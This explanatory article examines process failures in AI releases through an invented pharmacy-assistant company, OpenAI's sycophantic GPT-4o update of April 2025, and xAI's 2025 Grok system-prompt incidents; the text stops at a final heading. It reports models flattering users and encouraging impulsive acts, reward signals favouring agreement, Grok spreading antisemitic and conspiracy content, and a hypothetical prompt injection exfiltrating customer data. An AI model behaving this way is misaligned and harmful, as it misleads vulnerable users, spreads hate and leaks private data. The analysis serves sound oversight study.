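# Organizational process failures in the release and review of AI systems

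## How an AI model reaches its users and where the process can fail

A company that builds an AI system checks it before and after release through tests, expert reviews, approvals, small trials and monitoring. A process failure occurs when one of these checks is missing, skipped, done wrongly or overridden. The model may be sound, or it may have a fault that an ordinary test would have caught. In either case, the problem is in how the organization worked, and retraining the model will not fix that.

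Developers often update large language models, the technology behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and each update is another chance for the process to fail. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shipped five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This post-mortem on an update that had made the model too eager to please also explains, step by step, how the company reviewed updates at the time.

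### The model and the system around it

A model is a set of weights, the numbers that training has fixed. Users always interact with the weights through a larger system, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user message), routing code that picks which model or server answers a request, default settings, and product code for features like memory and search. Changing any of these can change the model's behavior even when the weights stay the same.

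In April 2025, OpenAI responded to GPT‑4o's sycophancy by changing the system prompt and the model separately. It first edited the system prompt, late on a Sunday, to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday it began restoring the older model, which took about 24 hours. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed changes to both training and system prompts among the remedies.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that safety is a property of the whole deployed stack and that no single score for the model can capture it. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new measurements, but the practical point hardly needs any. A test result holds for the combination of weights and settings that the testers ran and is an educated guess for any other combination.

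### From training to rollback

Tarnbrook, an invented company, runs a chat assistant for a pharmacy chain's customers and reviews updates to it much as OpenAI reviewed its own in spring 2025. The company wants the assistant to give shorter, friendlier answers. The example exaggerates by having something go wrong at every step, but each mistake is an ordinary one.

Training starts from a base model that has learned to predict text. Tarnbrook's engineers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then run reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and the training code adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines many scores, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each score counts affects the model's behavior. At Tarnbrook, an engineer connects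 the grader to text it was not meant to score, and no second person reviews the run's settings.

The next step is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, with a separate group for safety. Only some were release gates, meaning checks that can stop a launch. The safety gates dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI used its tests for deception and for hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to block launches. For models that might be among the most capable, it also tested for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For big launches, it described its safety testing in a system card, a public report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards. Tarnbrook has one gate that its pharmacists care about,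 a set of questions on dosage. The team runs it on Monday's version of the model, trains for three more days, and ships Thursday's version without repeating the test.

Then people who know the product spend time talking to it to catch problems that don't show up in the scores. OpenAI's staff call these sessions "vibe checks". Tarnbrook's two expert testers normally get a week for this, but this time they get an afternoon, and they sign the form. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is present but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge independently.

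The release needs approval, and Tarnbrook's head of product gives it based on a one-page summary that leaves out a test the model failed.

After getting approval, the engineers configure the system around the model. One of them adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant not to sound alarmist. Nobody else reads this tiny edit, and nobody reruns the dosage questions.

A trial follows, usually an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI made its final launch decision only after seeing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so approval does not always come before the trial. Tarnbrook looked only at thumbs-up ratings. It had also rewarded the model for these ratings in training, so the model had already learned to get them and the trial could hardly have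 gone badly.

Tarnbrook's procedure for the full rollout has three stages, reaching 5, 25 and then 100 percent of customers, with a day between stages. On Friday evening, an engineer goes straight from 5 to 100 percent.

Monitoring can now limit the damage if it measures the quality of the model's answers, but the dashboards track response times and server errors, which look normal. Pharmacists have begun to complain about strange answers, but their complaints go to a support queue that the model team does not read.

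The team finally hears of the problem on Sunday and orders a rollback, which returns the live service to an earlier version. It restores the old weights but forgets to remove the new line from the system prompt, so customers get a combination that nobody has tested. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that organizations set concrete thresholds in advance for stopping a release or rolling it back. Such thresholds would have spared Tarnbrook an argument on Sunday afternoon, but they would not have prevented the mistake with the system prompt.

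### Flaws, vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses

Suppose that after the update the assistant agrees when a customer insists on a wrong maximum dose of a painkiller. The old version did not, so this is a regression, a behavior that was acceptable before a change and is worse after it. It is also a flaw, which is any reproducible condition in an AI system that can lead to harm, with or without an attacker.

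The update also turned on, by default, a feature that lets the assistant read web pages. A page with hidden instructions can make the assistant send a customer's order history to a stranger. This second flaw is also a vulnerability, because someone could exploit it to cause harm.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public label for one vulnerability, so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same one. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalog of the types of weakness that can lead to vulnerabilities. For example, CWE-798 covers passwords or keys written into a product's source code.

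Security practice defines "vulnerability" fairly narrowly. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) describes a vulnerability as something an attacker can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Conditions without a security impact should not count, while insecure default settings generally should. Tarnbrook's web feature would probably qualify, but the dosage advice probably would not, even though it is more likely to put someone in hospital. People disagree about whether process failures themselves belong in catalogs of this kind.

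Flaws and vulnerabilities are conditions that can exist in a system for months with nothing happening, while incidents and near misses are events. If a customer takes the wrong dose and falls ill, Tarnbrook has an incident, an event in which harm occurs or a safeguard fails. If the customer repeats the number at the counter and the pharmacist corrects it, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The two terms overlap a little because a safeguard can fail without anyone getting hurt. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* avoids the overlap by keeping "AI incident" for actual harm and calling a potential danger an "AI hazard". Incident counts that use different definitions will therefore not match.

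The rushed afternoon of expert testing and the one-page summary were process failures, which none of these words describes. With some luck, Tarnbrook could have had all of these process failures and still shipped an update with no flaws.

### Latent conditions

Luck plays a large part in the psychologist James Reason's explanation of accidents. In *Human error*, written for doctors, Reason (2000) contrasted two approaches. In the person approach, investigators look for whoever made the mistake. In the system approach, they assume that people err and ask how and why the defenses failed. Reason compared those defenses to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, and an accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up.

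He traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by the decisions of designers, procedure writers and senior managers, sometimes years before anything happens. Some latent conditions provoke errors, as time pressure and understaffing do. Others leave lasting gaps in the defenses, such as alarms nobody trusts or procedures nobody can follow. In an example from *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a glossary entry from the US health agency AHRQ, the active failure is programming an intravenous pump wrongly, and the latent condition is the hospital's use of several different types of pump, which makes such slips more likely.

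At Tarnbrook, the engineer who took the rollout from 5 to 100 percent committed an active failure. The latent conditions were a deployment tool that allowed the jump and a complaints queue that no one on the model team read. Both would remain if Tarnbrook fired the engineer. Reason's practical case for the system approach is that an organization can find and repair latent conditions before anyone slips, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee. Finding and repairing these conditions depends on people reporting mishaps and near misses, which they will do only if they trust that honest errors won't be held against them. Reason cited aviation maintenance, where reviewers judged about 90 percent of quality lapses blameless.

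The Swiss cheese model can mislead because its shifting holes suggest that weaknesses line up by coincidence. In an AI release, a single decision may create the same weakness in several layers. Tarnbrook did this when it rewarded thumbs-up ratings in training and then used them to judge the trial. Reason's concept of latent conditions allows for such shared causes, but people who are reassured by the number of review layers overlook them.

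### The normalization of deviance

A latent condition can lead to a failure without anyone noticing it, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which people repeatedly noticed the problem and carried on.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Shuttles had been returning with damaged O-rings for years. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F, and managers overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A presidential commission's report left the impression that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule.

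Vaughan began studying NASA because it looked like a good example of organizational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how her archival research changed her mind. In the thirteenth month of the project, she compared the three most controversial apparent rule violations with NASA's written procedures and found that all three complied. For instance, the commission had been angry that a manager kept "waiving" a formal launch constraint on the boosters, which its members took to mean ignoring it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and allowed an exception.

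Vaughan found that the same sequence repeated from launch to launch. Engineers would find O-ring damage after a flight, treat it as a sign of possible danger, analyze it, and reclassify it as an acceptable risk. When the next mission returned safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting the same damage again, and then somewhat more. Vaughan called this "an incremental descent into poor judgment" and named the overall pattern the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed the final launch had written the risk assessments that supported earlier launches.

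She gave three causes, which had to act together. Each decision strengthened a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. Managers and engineers were so used to cost and schedule pressure that they saw compromise as normal. The organization's structure also kept people who could have intervened from seeing how serious the problem was. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers and existed to challenge the engineers' risk assessments. At the lowest tier, people argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, the material had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, with the ambiguities removed, and the review approved the pattern it should have stopped. Tarnbrook's one-page summary is a smaller example of the same problem.

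In December 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red. He describes a growing habit of trusting what language models produce, especially in agents, which are programs that take actions on a user's behalf. In his account, "temporary" shortcuts become the new baseline because nothing bad has happened yet, and companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security. He points to agents that have formatted hard drives and wiped a production database. His warning is fair, but he argues by analogy from public examples. Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA's own documents, and nobody has published anything comparable about an AI company.

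The phrase "normalization of deviance" has also come to be used more loosely. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short post recommending Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) explains deviance as ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing standards, and getting away with it. But the people Vaughan studied had followed the protocols. An investigator who looks only for broken rules at an AI company could therefore miss a standard that is slipping from one release to the next. It would be better to examine the exceptions managers granted and the thresholds they moved.

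### Five questions for every case

Both bodies of work push the inquiry away from whoever pressed the button. Five questions make it possible to compare one case with another.

1. Which check did the process require? The requirement may come from the company's own policy, a public promise or a law. Sometimes nobody had required a check that the risk plainly called for, and then the missing requirement is itself the failure.

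2. How did the check fail? Tarnbrook ran its dosage test on the wrong version, skipped the 25 percent stage of its rollout and approved the release on an incomplete summary. Each of these needs a different repair.

3. How long did exposure last? The clock starts with the first user who received the faulty version, which includes users in the trial, and it runs until the last one stopped receiving it. Tarnbrook would be tempted to count from Friday evening to Sunday. The trial group had the update earlier, and the line in the system prompt outlived the rollback. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking the average time to detection and recovery, and it helps to keep the two apart: slow detection points to poor monitoring, slow recovery to poor rollback.

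4. Who detected it? It might be the company's monitoring, an employee, a customer, an outside researcher or a journalist. When outsiders get there first, the internal checks either missed the problem or raised a signal that nobody acted on.

5. What evidence shows that the fix worked? A company's announcement that it has changed its process is weak evidence. A repeat of the failed test on the live system is better, and so is a record of the new gate actually stopping a release. Companies seldom publish such records, so the answer often rests on the company's word unless an auditor with inside access can check it.

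## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

A sycophantic language model agrees with its users or tells them what they want to hear, even when that is false or unwise. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it absurdly sycophantic. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the updated model had also done worse, validating doubts, fueling anger and urging people toward impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

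The cereal cafe example comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The investigation adds details missing from OpenAI's two accounts and contradicts them in places.

### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining at once. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, then patched the system prompt late on Sunday night. On Monday they began the rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported from Altman's posts that free users got the older model back overnight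 and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday.

Most people therefore had the update for about four days, and some paying customers for about five. The small trial group had it earlier, but neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the length of the trial.

Sunday's patch to the system prompt was a stopgap. Editing a system prompt is easy but changes a model's behavior less than further training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Training had put the flattery into the weights, so removing it required different weights.

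The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Staff called the April update HH and the restored version, which dated from late March, GG. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. But GG was better at math, science and coding than its predecessors, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further. The company's first statement described the restored model as having "more balanced behavior", which was true compared with HH. But users were exposed to the milder flaw for more than four months, from late March until GPT-5 became the default in August.

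There were warning signs before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigations team was then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but nobody was searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

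### How the reward signals combined

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one updated model. The candidate changes for the April update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

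An invented example shows how this can happen. A user shows the model a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. The feedback signal gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9, because people like praise. If feedback carries a share *w* of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* overall and the flattering answer scores 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The two tie when *w* is 3/7, or about 43%, and training favors the flattering answer when *w* is higher.

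| Weight on feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.755 | 0.560 |
| 30% | 0.710 | 0.620 |
| 45% | 0.665 | 0.680 |

If three separate changes each move 15 points of weight toward signals that favor agreement, an engineer who tests any one of them will find that honest answers still score much higher than flattering ones. Honest answers also score higher with any two of the changes, and flattering answers score higher only with all three. OpenAI evaluated the combined model but had no test for sycophancy.

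The real weights are not public, and memory or fresher data may have had effects that this arithmetic does not capture. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which staff examined the ingredients of HH that Monday and found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

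Training can turn small leads, such as this one of 0.015, into large changes in behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its model, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The paper proves that sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing with a user's false belief correlates positively with e^(β*r*) across the answers the starting model would give. When β is small, this condition reduces to agreeing answers earning a higher average reward than correcting ones.

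Suppose the model in the invented example starts out flattering 20% of the time. If feedback carries 60% of the weight, flattery earns a reward of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for not flattering. With that same reward gap, the model ends up flattering about 45% of the time when β is 10 and about 90% of the time when β is 30.

Shapira and colleagues also showed that checking average rewards is not a complete defense. Under strong optimization pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even when correcting answers score better on average. Reward gaps in favor of agreement were common in their experiments with several models and datasets. They did not have OpenAI's data, so their work shows that the company's explanation is plausible but does not confirm it.

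### What each check showed

OpenAI trained many versions of the update with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety.

The offline evaluations, which OpenAI runs on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees a model, generally looked good, including those for behavior. But none of the tests in the deployment process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as models mirroring their users and people relying on models emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The omission is hard to excuse because OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A researcher had also identified the risk in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

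Even if OpenAI had run such a test in April, a bad result might not have stopped the launch, because the company had no rule requiring it to act on the result. It would probably have used the test to track progress, as it did its tests for deception and hallucination.

The safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they covered harms other than sycophancy. Most tested for misuse by malicious users, and some covered high-stakes questions about suicide or health. They could miss a model that gave a sincere user too much encouragement for a bad plan, because that user has no malicious intent and may never mention suicide or health.

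HH performed best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. People may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because it flatters them, and the return rate does not distinguish between the two. Like Tarnbrook, OpenAI also made the mistake of counting thumbs-up ratings in the trial after using them in training.

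According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried more about its changed tone and style, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them the team thought HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and gave users exaggerated approval. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

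The two versions can be reconciled, though only narrowly. OpenAI also wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Slack channel may have been part of that discussion without any tester using the word in a review of HH. If so, the company's sentence is accurate but misleading about what its staff knew.

OpenAI then launched the update, which had done well in evaluations and pleased trial users, despite what it called the testers' "subjective flags". It had no rule for how much an expert's unease should count, so the testers could influence the decision but not veto it. In its post-mortem, the company called the launch "the wrong call".

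### Override or honest mistake

The expert testers were there to catch problems that the scores missed. They did, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the scores looked good. On this view, OpenAI overrode a safeguard, because a check is of little use if it counts only when it agrees with the others.

Former OpenAI employees were also critical. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety research, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to deploy a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

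The people who approved the launch have a reasonable defense, at least on OpenAI's version of events. They expected a fairly subtle update, and they had several measurements in its favor and only a vague feeling from experienced testers against it. Such testers probably find something to dislike in most releases. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often they had raised similar worries about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to say how much weight this warning deserved.

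The measurements were weaker evidence than they seemed, and OpenAI had an easy alternative to launching or shelving the update. It could have kept the trial small for another week while someone wrote a few hundred conversations containing bad ideas and counted how often HH praised those ideas.

If the testers said only that something felt off, launching was a poor but understandable decision, and the worse failure was that OpenAI had earlier written a rule against sycophancy without building a release test for it. If they named the problem before the launch, as the Times account suggests, "incomplete measurements" understates the failure. Both versions describe a process failure, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and in the second it also overrode its testers.

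In lawsuits announced on October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). These allegations fit HH only in part. OpenAI used return rates to help choose it, but withdrew it within days.

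OpenAI's post-mortem also supports a more favorable reading. The company wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. By that standard the process worked rather well. Staff recognized the problem within about two days of the full rollout, patched it the same night and reversed the update by Tuesday. By Friday they had published an explanation that Willison, who had found the first statement thin, compared to a good outage post-mortem. Many software companies release and revert quickly, which is sensible for a fault like a broken button.

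Relying on a rollback is less sensible when users act on what the product tells them, because a rollback does not undo decisions they have already made. OpenAI also learned of the problem from its whole user base, although the small trial was meant to reveal it with a few people. The version withdrawn in April, called HH, was easy to notice because its flattery was ridiculous. Another version, GG, flattered people less blatantly and remained the default for months. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Nobody can attribute those cases to the few days HH was in use, and some clearly involved other versions. The speed of the April rollback is therefore a poor guide to how well OpenAI was controlling sycophancy in general.

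### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its May 2 post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. These concerns could block a launch even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

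The sycophancy test arrived first, in August 2025, when OpenAI published scores in the GPT-5 system card. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores being better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so part of the improvement may reflect the model learning to avoid what the grader penalized. Figures from real traffic are somewhat better evidence. In early A/B tests, the fast model's sycophancy was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

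Outside groups found improvement on related problems. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, and Stanford psychiatrists judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. MIT researchers found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises but weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. The new model was therefore probably safer, but neither group could tell whether the release process had improved.

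A small update soon after GPT-5's launch gives some evidence of whether OpenAI kept this promise. OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The message is quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI had not announced the April update, HH, in advance and had no sycophancy test to run on it. But the GPT-5 message gave no score and listed no limitations, so OpenAI only partly kept its promise.

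Since then, OpenAI has been inconsistent about publishing test results when it releases updates. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It published the safety evaluations more than three weeks later, on October 27, in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). But it published safety evaluations for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT at launch.

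OpenAI has not published a sycophancy score with every release. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a default-style chat model released that May, has no section on sycophancy. It does report tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance. OpenAI called the difference statistically insignificant, noted that a review during online experiments had found no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate why the offline and online results disagreed. The company may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can no longer compare scores from one release to the next.

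OpenAI's promise to block launches over behavior is the hardest to verify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use, but OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking ability and autonomy. OpenAI does not appear to have published a case in which it stopped a ChatGPT update because testers disliked the model's personality. It may have done so without disclosing it, so the lack of a published case is little evidence of whether OpenAI has kept the promise.

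The withdrawal of GPT-4o showed how hard it can be to act on such a judgment when users disagree. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred its warmth. The restored model had scored nearly three times worse than its replacement on OpenAI's own sycophancy test. There was a case for restoring it, since paying customers had asked for it and the removal had been abrupt. But OpenAI had again put what users liked ahead of a known problem with the model's behavior.

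OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Its notice said that 0.1% of users still used the model each day (OpenAI, 2026), which could have meant hundreds of thousands of people. The Decoder reported that more than 20,000 people signed petitions, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users trying to recreate the model. Altman said that some users loved the model and that it was harming some users.

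The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI, telling employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, and daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done best.

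## Changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025

OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery on a Sunday night by editing the system prompt, which works quickly because it requires no retraining. That speed also makes a bad edit dangerous, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found three times in 2025. Its chatbot, Grok, is available on its own website and replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it. In February, Grok followed an instruction to disregard certain criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. In May, it answered questions about baseball with remarks about South African farmers, and in July it praised Hitler. xAI blamed unauthorized edits for the first two incidents and leftover code for the third.

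### February: one employee acting alone

About a week after Grok 3's release, X users asked it who spread the most misinformation. In its reasoning, they found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the prompt change on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out. He didn't say when the change was made, so outsiders cannot tell how long it was in effect.

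"If you ask me, the system is working as it should," Babuschkin wrote. He was right that letting users see Grok's prompt helped them catch the problem, but they caught it only after release. In Reason's terms, the latent condition was that one person could rewrite Grok's instructions for everyone, which had little to do with that person's previous employer. xAI does not appear to have promised any change to its procedures.

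Removing the line did not fully restore Grok's earlier answers. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), tests in April showed that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about these controls.

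### May: an edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, an xAI employee changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a baseless claim that Musk had promoted. Computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers (Newsday, 2025). Because Grok kept making nearly identical points, Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer and accidentally made it appear far too often, which is a guess but fits the bot's behavior.

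X users shared screenshots, and New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern. The pattern lasted "a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The next day, Grok also expressed skepticism about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the same edit, in which case the edit's effects lasted longer. xAI did not clarify whether the two were connected.

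Late on Thursday, nearly two days after the edit, xAI wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. This time a review was required, but it was a weak safeguard because one employee could skip it in the middle of the night. xAI did not name the employee, give a motive or explain how the bypass worked. It also never released the text of the instruction, which Kröger and Barkett (2025) mention in *Don't Change My View* because they would have liked to use it in their research.

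xAI promised three things. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, for problems that its automated systems missed.

### July: old instructions return

Less than eight weeks later, xAI made two changes within days of each other, and accounts of what followed often run them together.

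The first change was deliberate. In June, Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added instructions to the published prompt for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated. When The New York Times asked the violence question again, Grok associated the left with more incidents. By July 11, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

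xAI described the second change as an accident. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, the company updated code "upstream" of the X bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives its input. The update added a block of old instructions that xAI had stopped using. The instructions, listed in a company statement that *Groks instructies* reproduces, were to mention related news, match the tone of the post Grok was answering, write like a human, and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

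On Tuesday Grok called itself "MechaHitler", repeated slurs about Jewish surnames and said Hitler was the man to deal with the people it was attacking. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that far-right figures soon noticed and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it further. According to xAI, its staff saw bad responses that morning and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update.

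xAI apologized, deleted the block and rewrote the code around it. Staff then simulated the threads that had gone wrong to confirm the fix. The company also announced new monitoring and "pre-release processes" but did not describe them.

### What the ablation found

To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove or alter one part of a system to learn what it does. To test a prompt this way, an engineer can take a thread that produced a hateful reply, delete one instruction, and generate many new replies, because the model's answers vary between attempts. If hateful replies become rare, the deleted line contributed to them. The engineer then restores that line and deletes another. Lines can also act together, so a careful test removes them in combinations.

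xAI blamed three instructions, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One was the line about not being afraid to offend. The others told Grok to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply "just like a human" and keep it engaging. xAI concluded that together they made Grok put engagement above its other values and reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. Two of the three would suit a restaurant's social media account.

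The company did not publish how many replies it generated, how staff judged them or what happened when they removed each line alone, so outsiders cannot check the result. The ablation also leaves open what the weekend's "politically incorrect" line contributed. NPR, writing before xAI's explanation, had named that line as the apparent cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer tests every combination on 1,000 provocative threads:

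| "Politically incorrect" line | Restored block | Hateful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0 |
| Present | Absent | 2 |
| Absent | Present | 5 |
| Present | Present | 60 |

Removing the restored block cuts hateful replies from 60 to 2, and removing the published line instead cuts them from 60 to 5, so both contribute. An engineer who tested only the removal of the block would not learn that the line also contributed. xAI has not disclosed whether it tested removing the line.

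The timing supports xAI's diagnosis. The published line was live by Monday, and the worst posts came on Tuesday, after the old block had returned. xAI also removed the published line on Tuesday. Its staff apparently believed their diagnosis, since they later put back a version that asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported.

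The historian Angus Johnston rejected the explanation as "easily falsified". In one of the most widely shared exchanges, Grok started the antisemitism itself, with no earlier bigoted post and despite objections from several users, according to TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025). This is good evidence against Musk's claim that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". It is weaker evidence against the ablation's result, because an instruction not to fear giving offense can produce antisemitism without a bigoted post to imitate. The restored block was probably the trigger, but it is unknown how much the published line added.

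### Why a few lines need the same review as code

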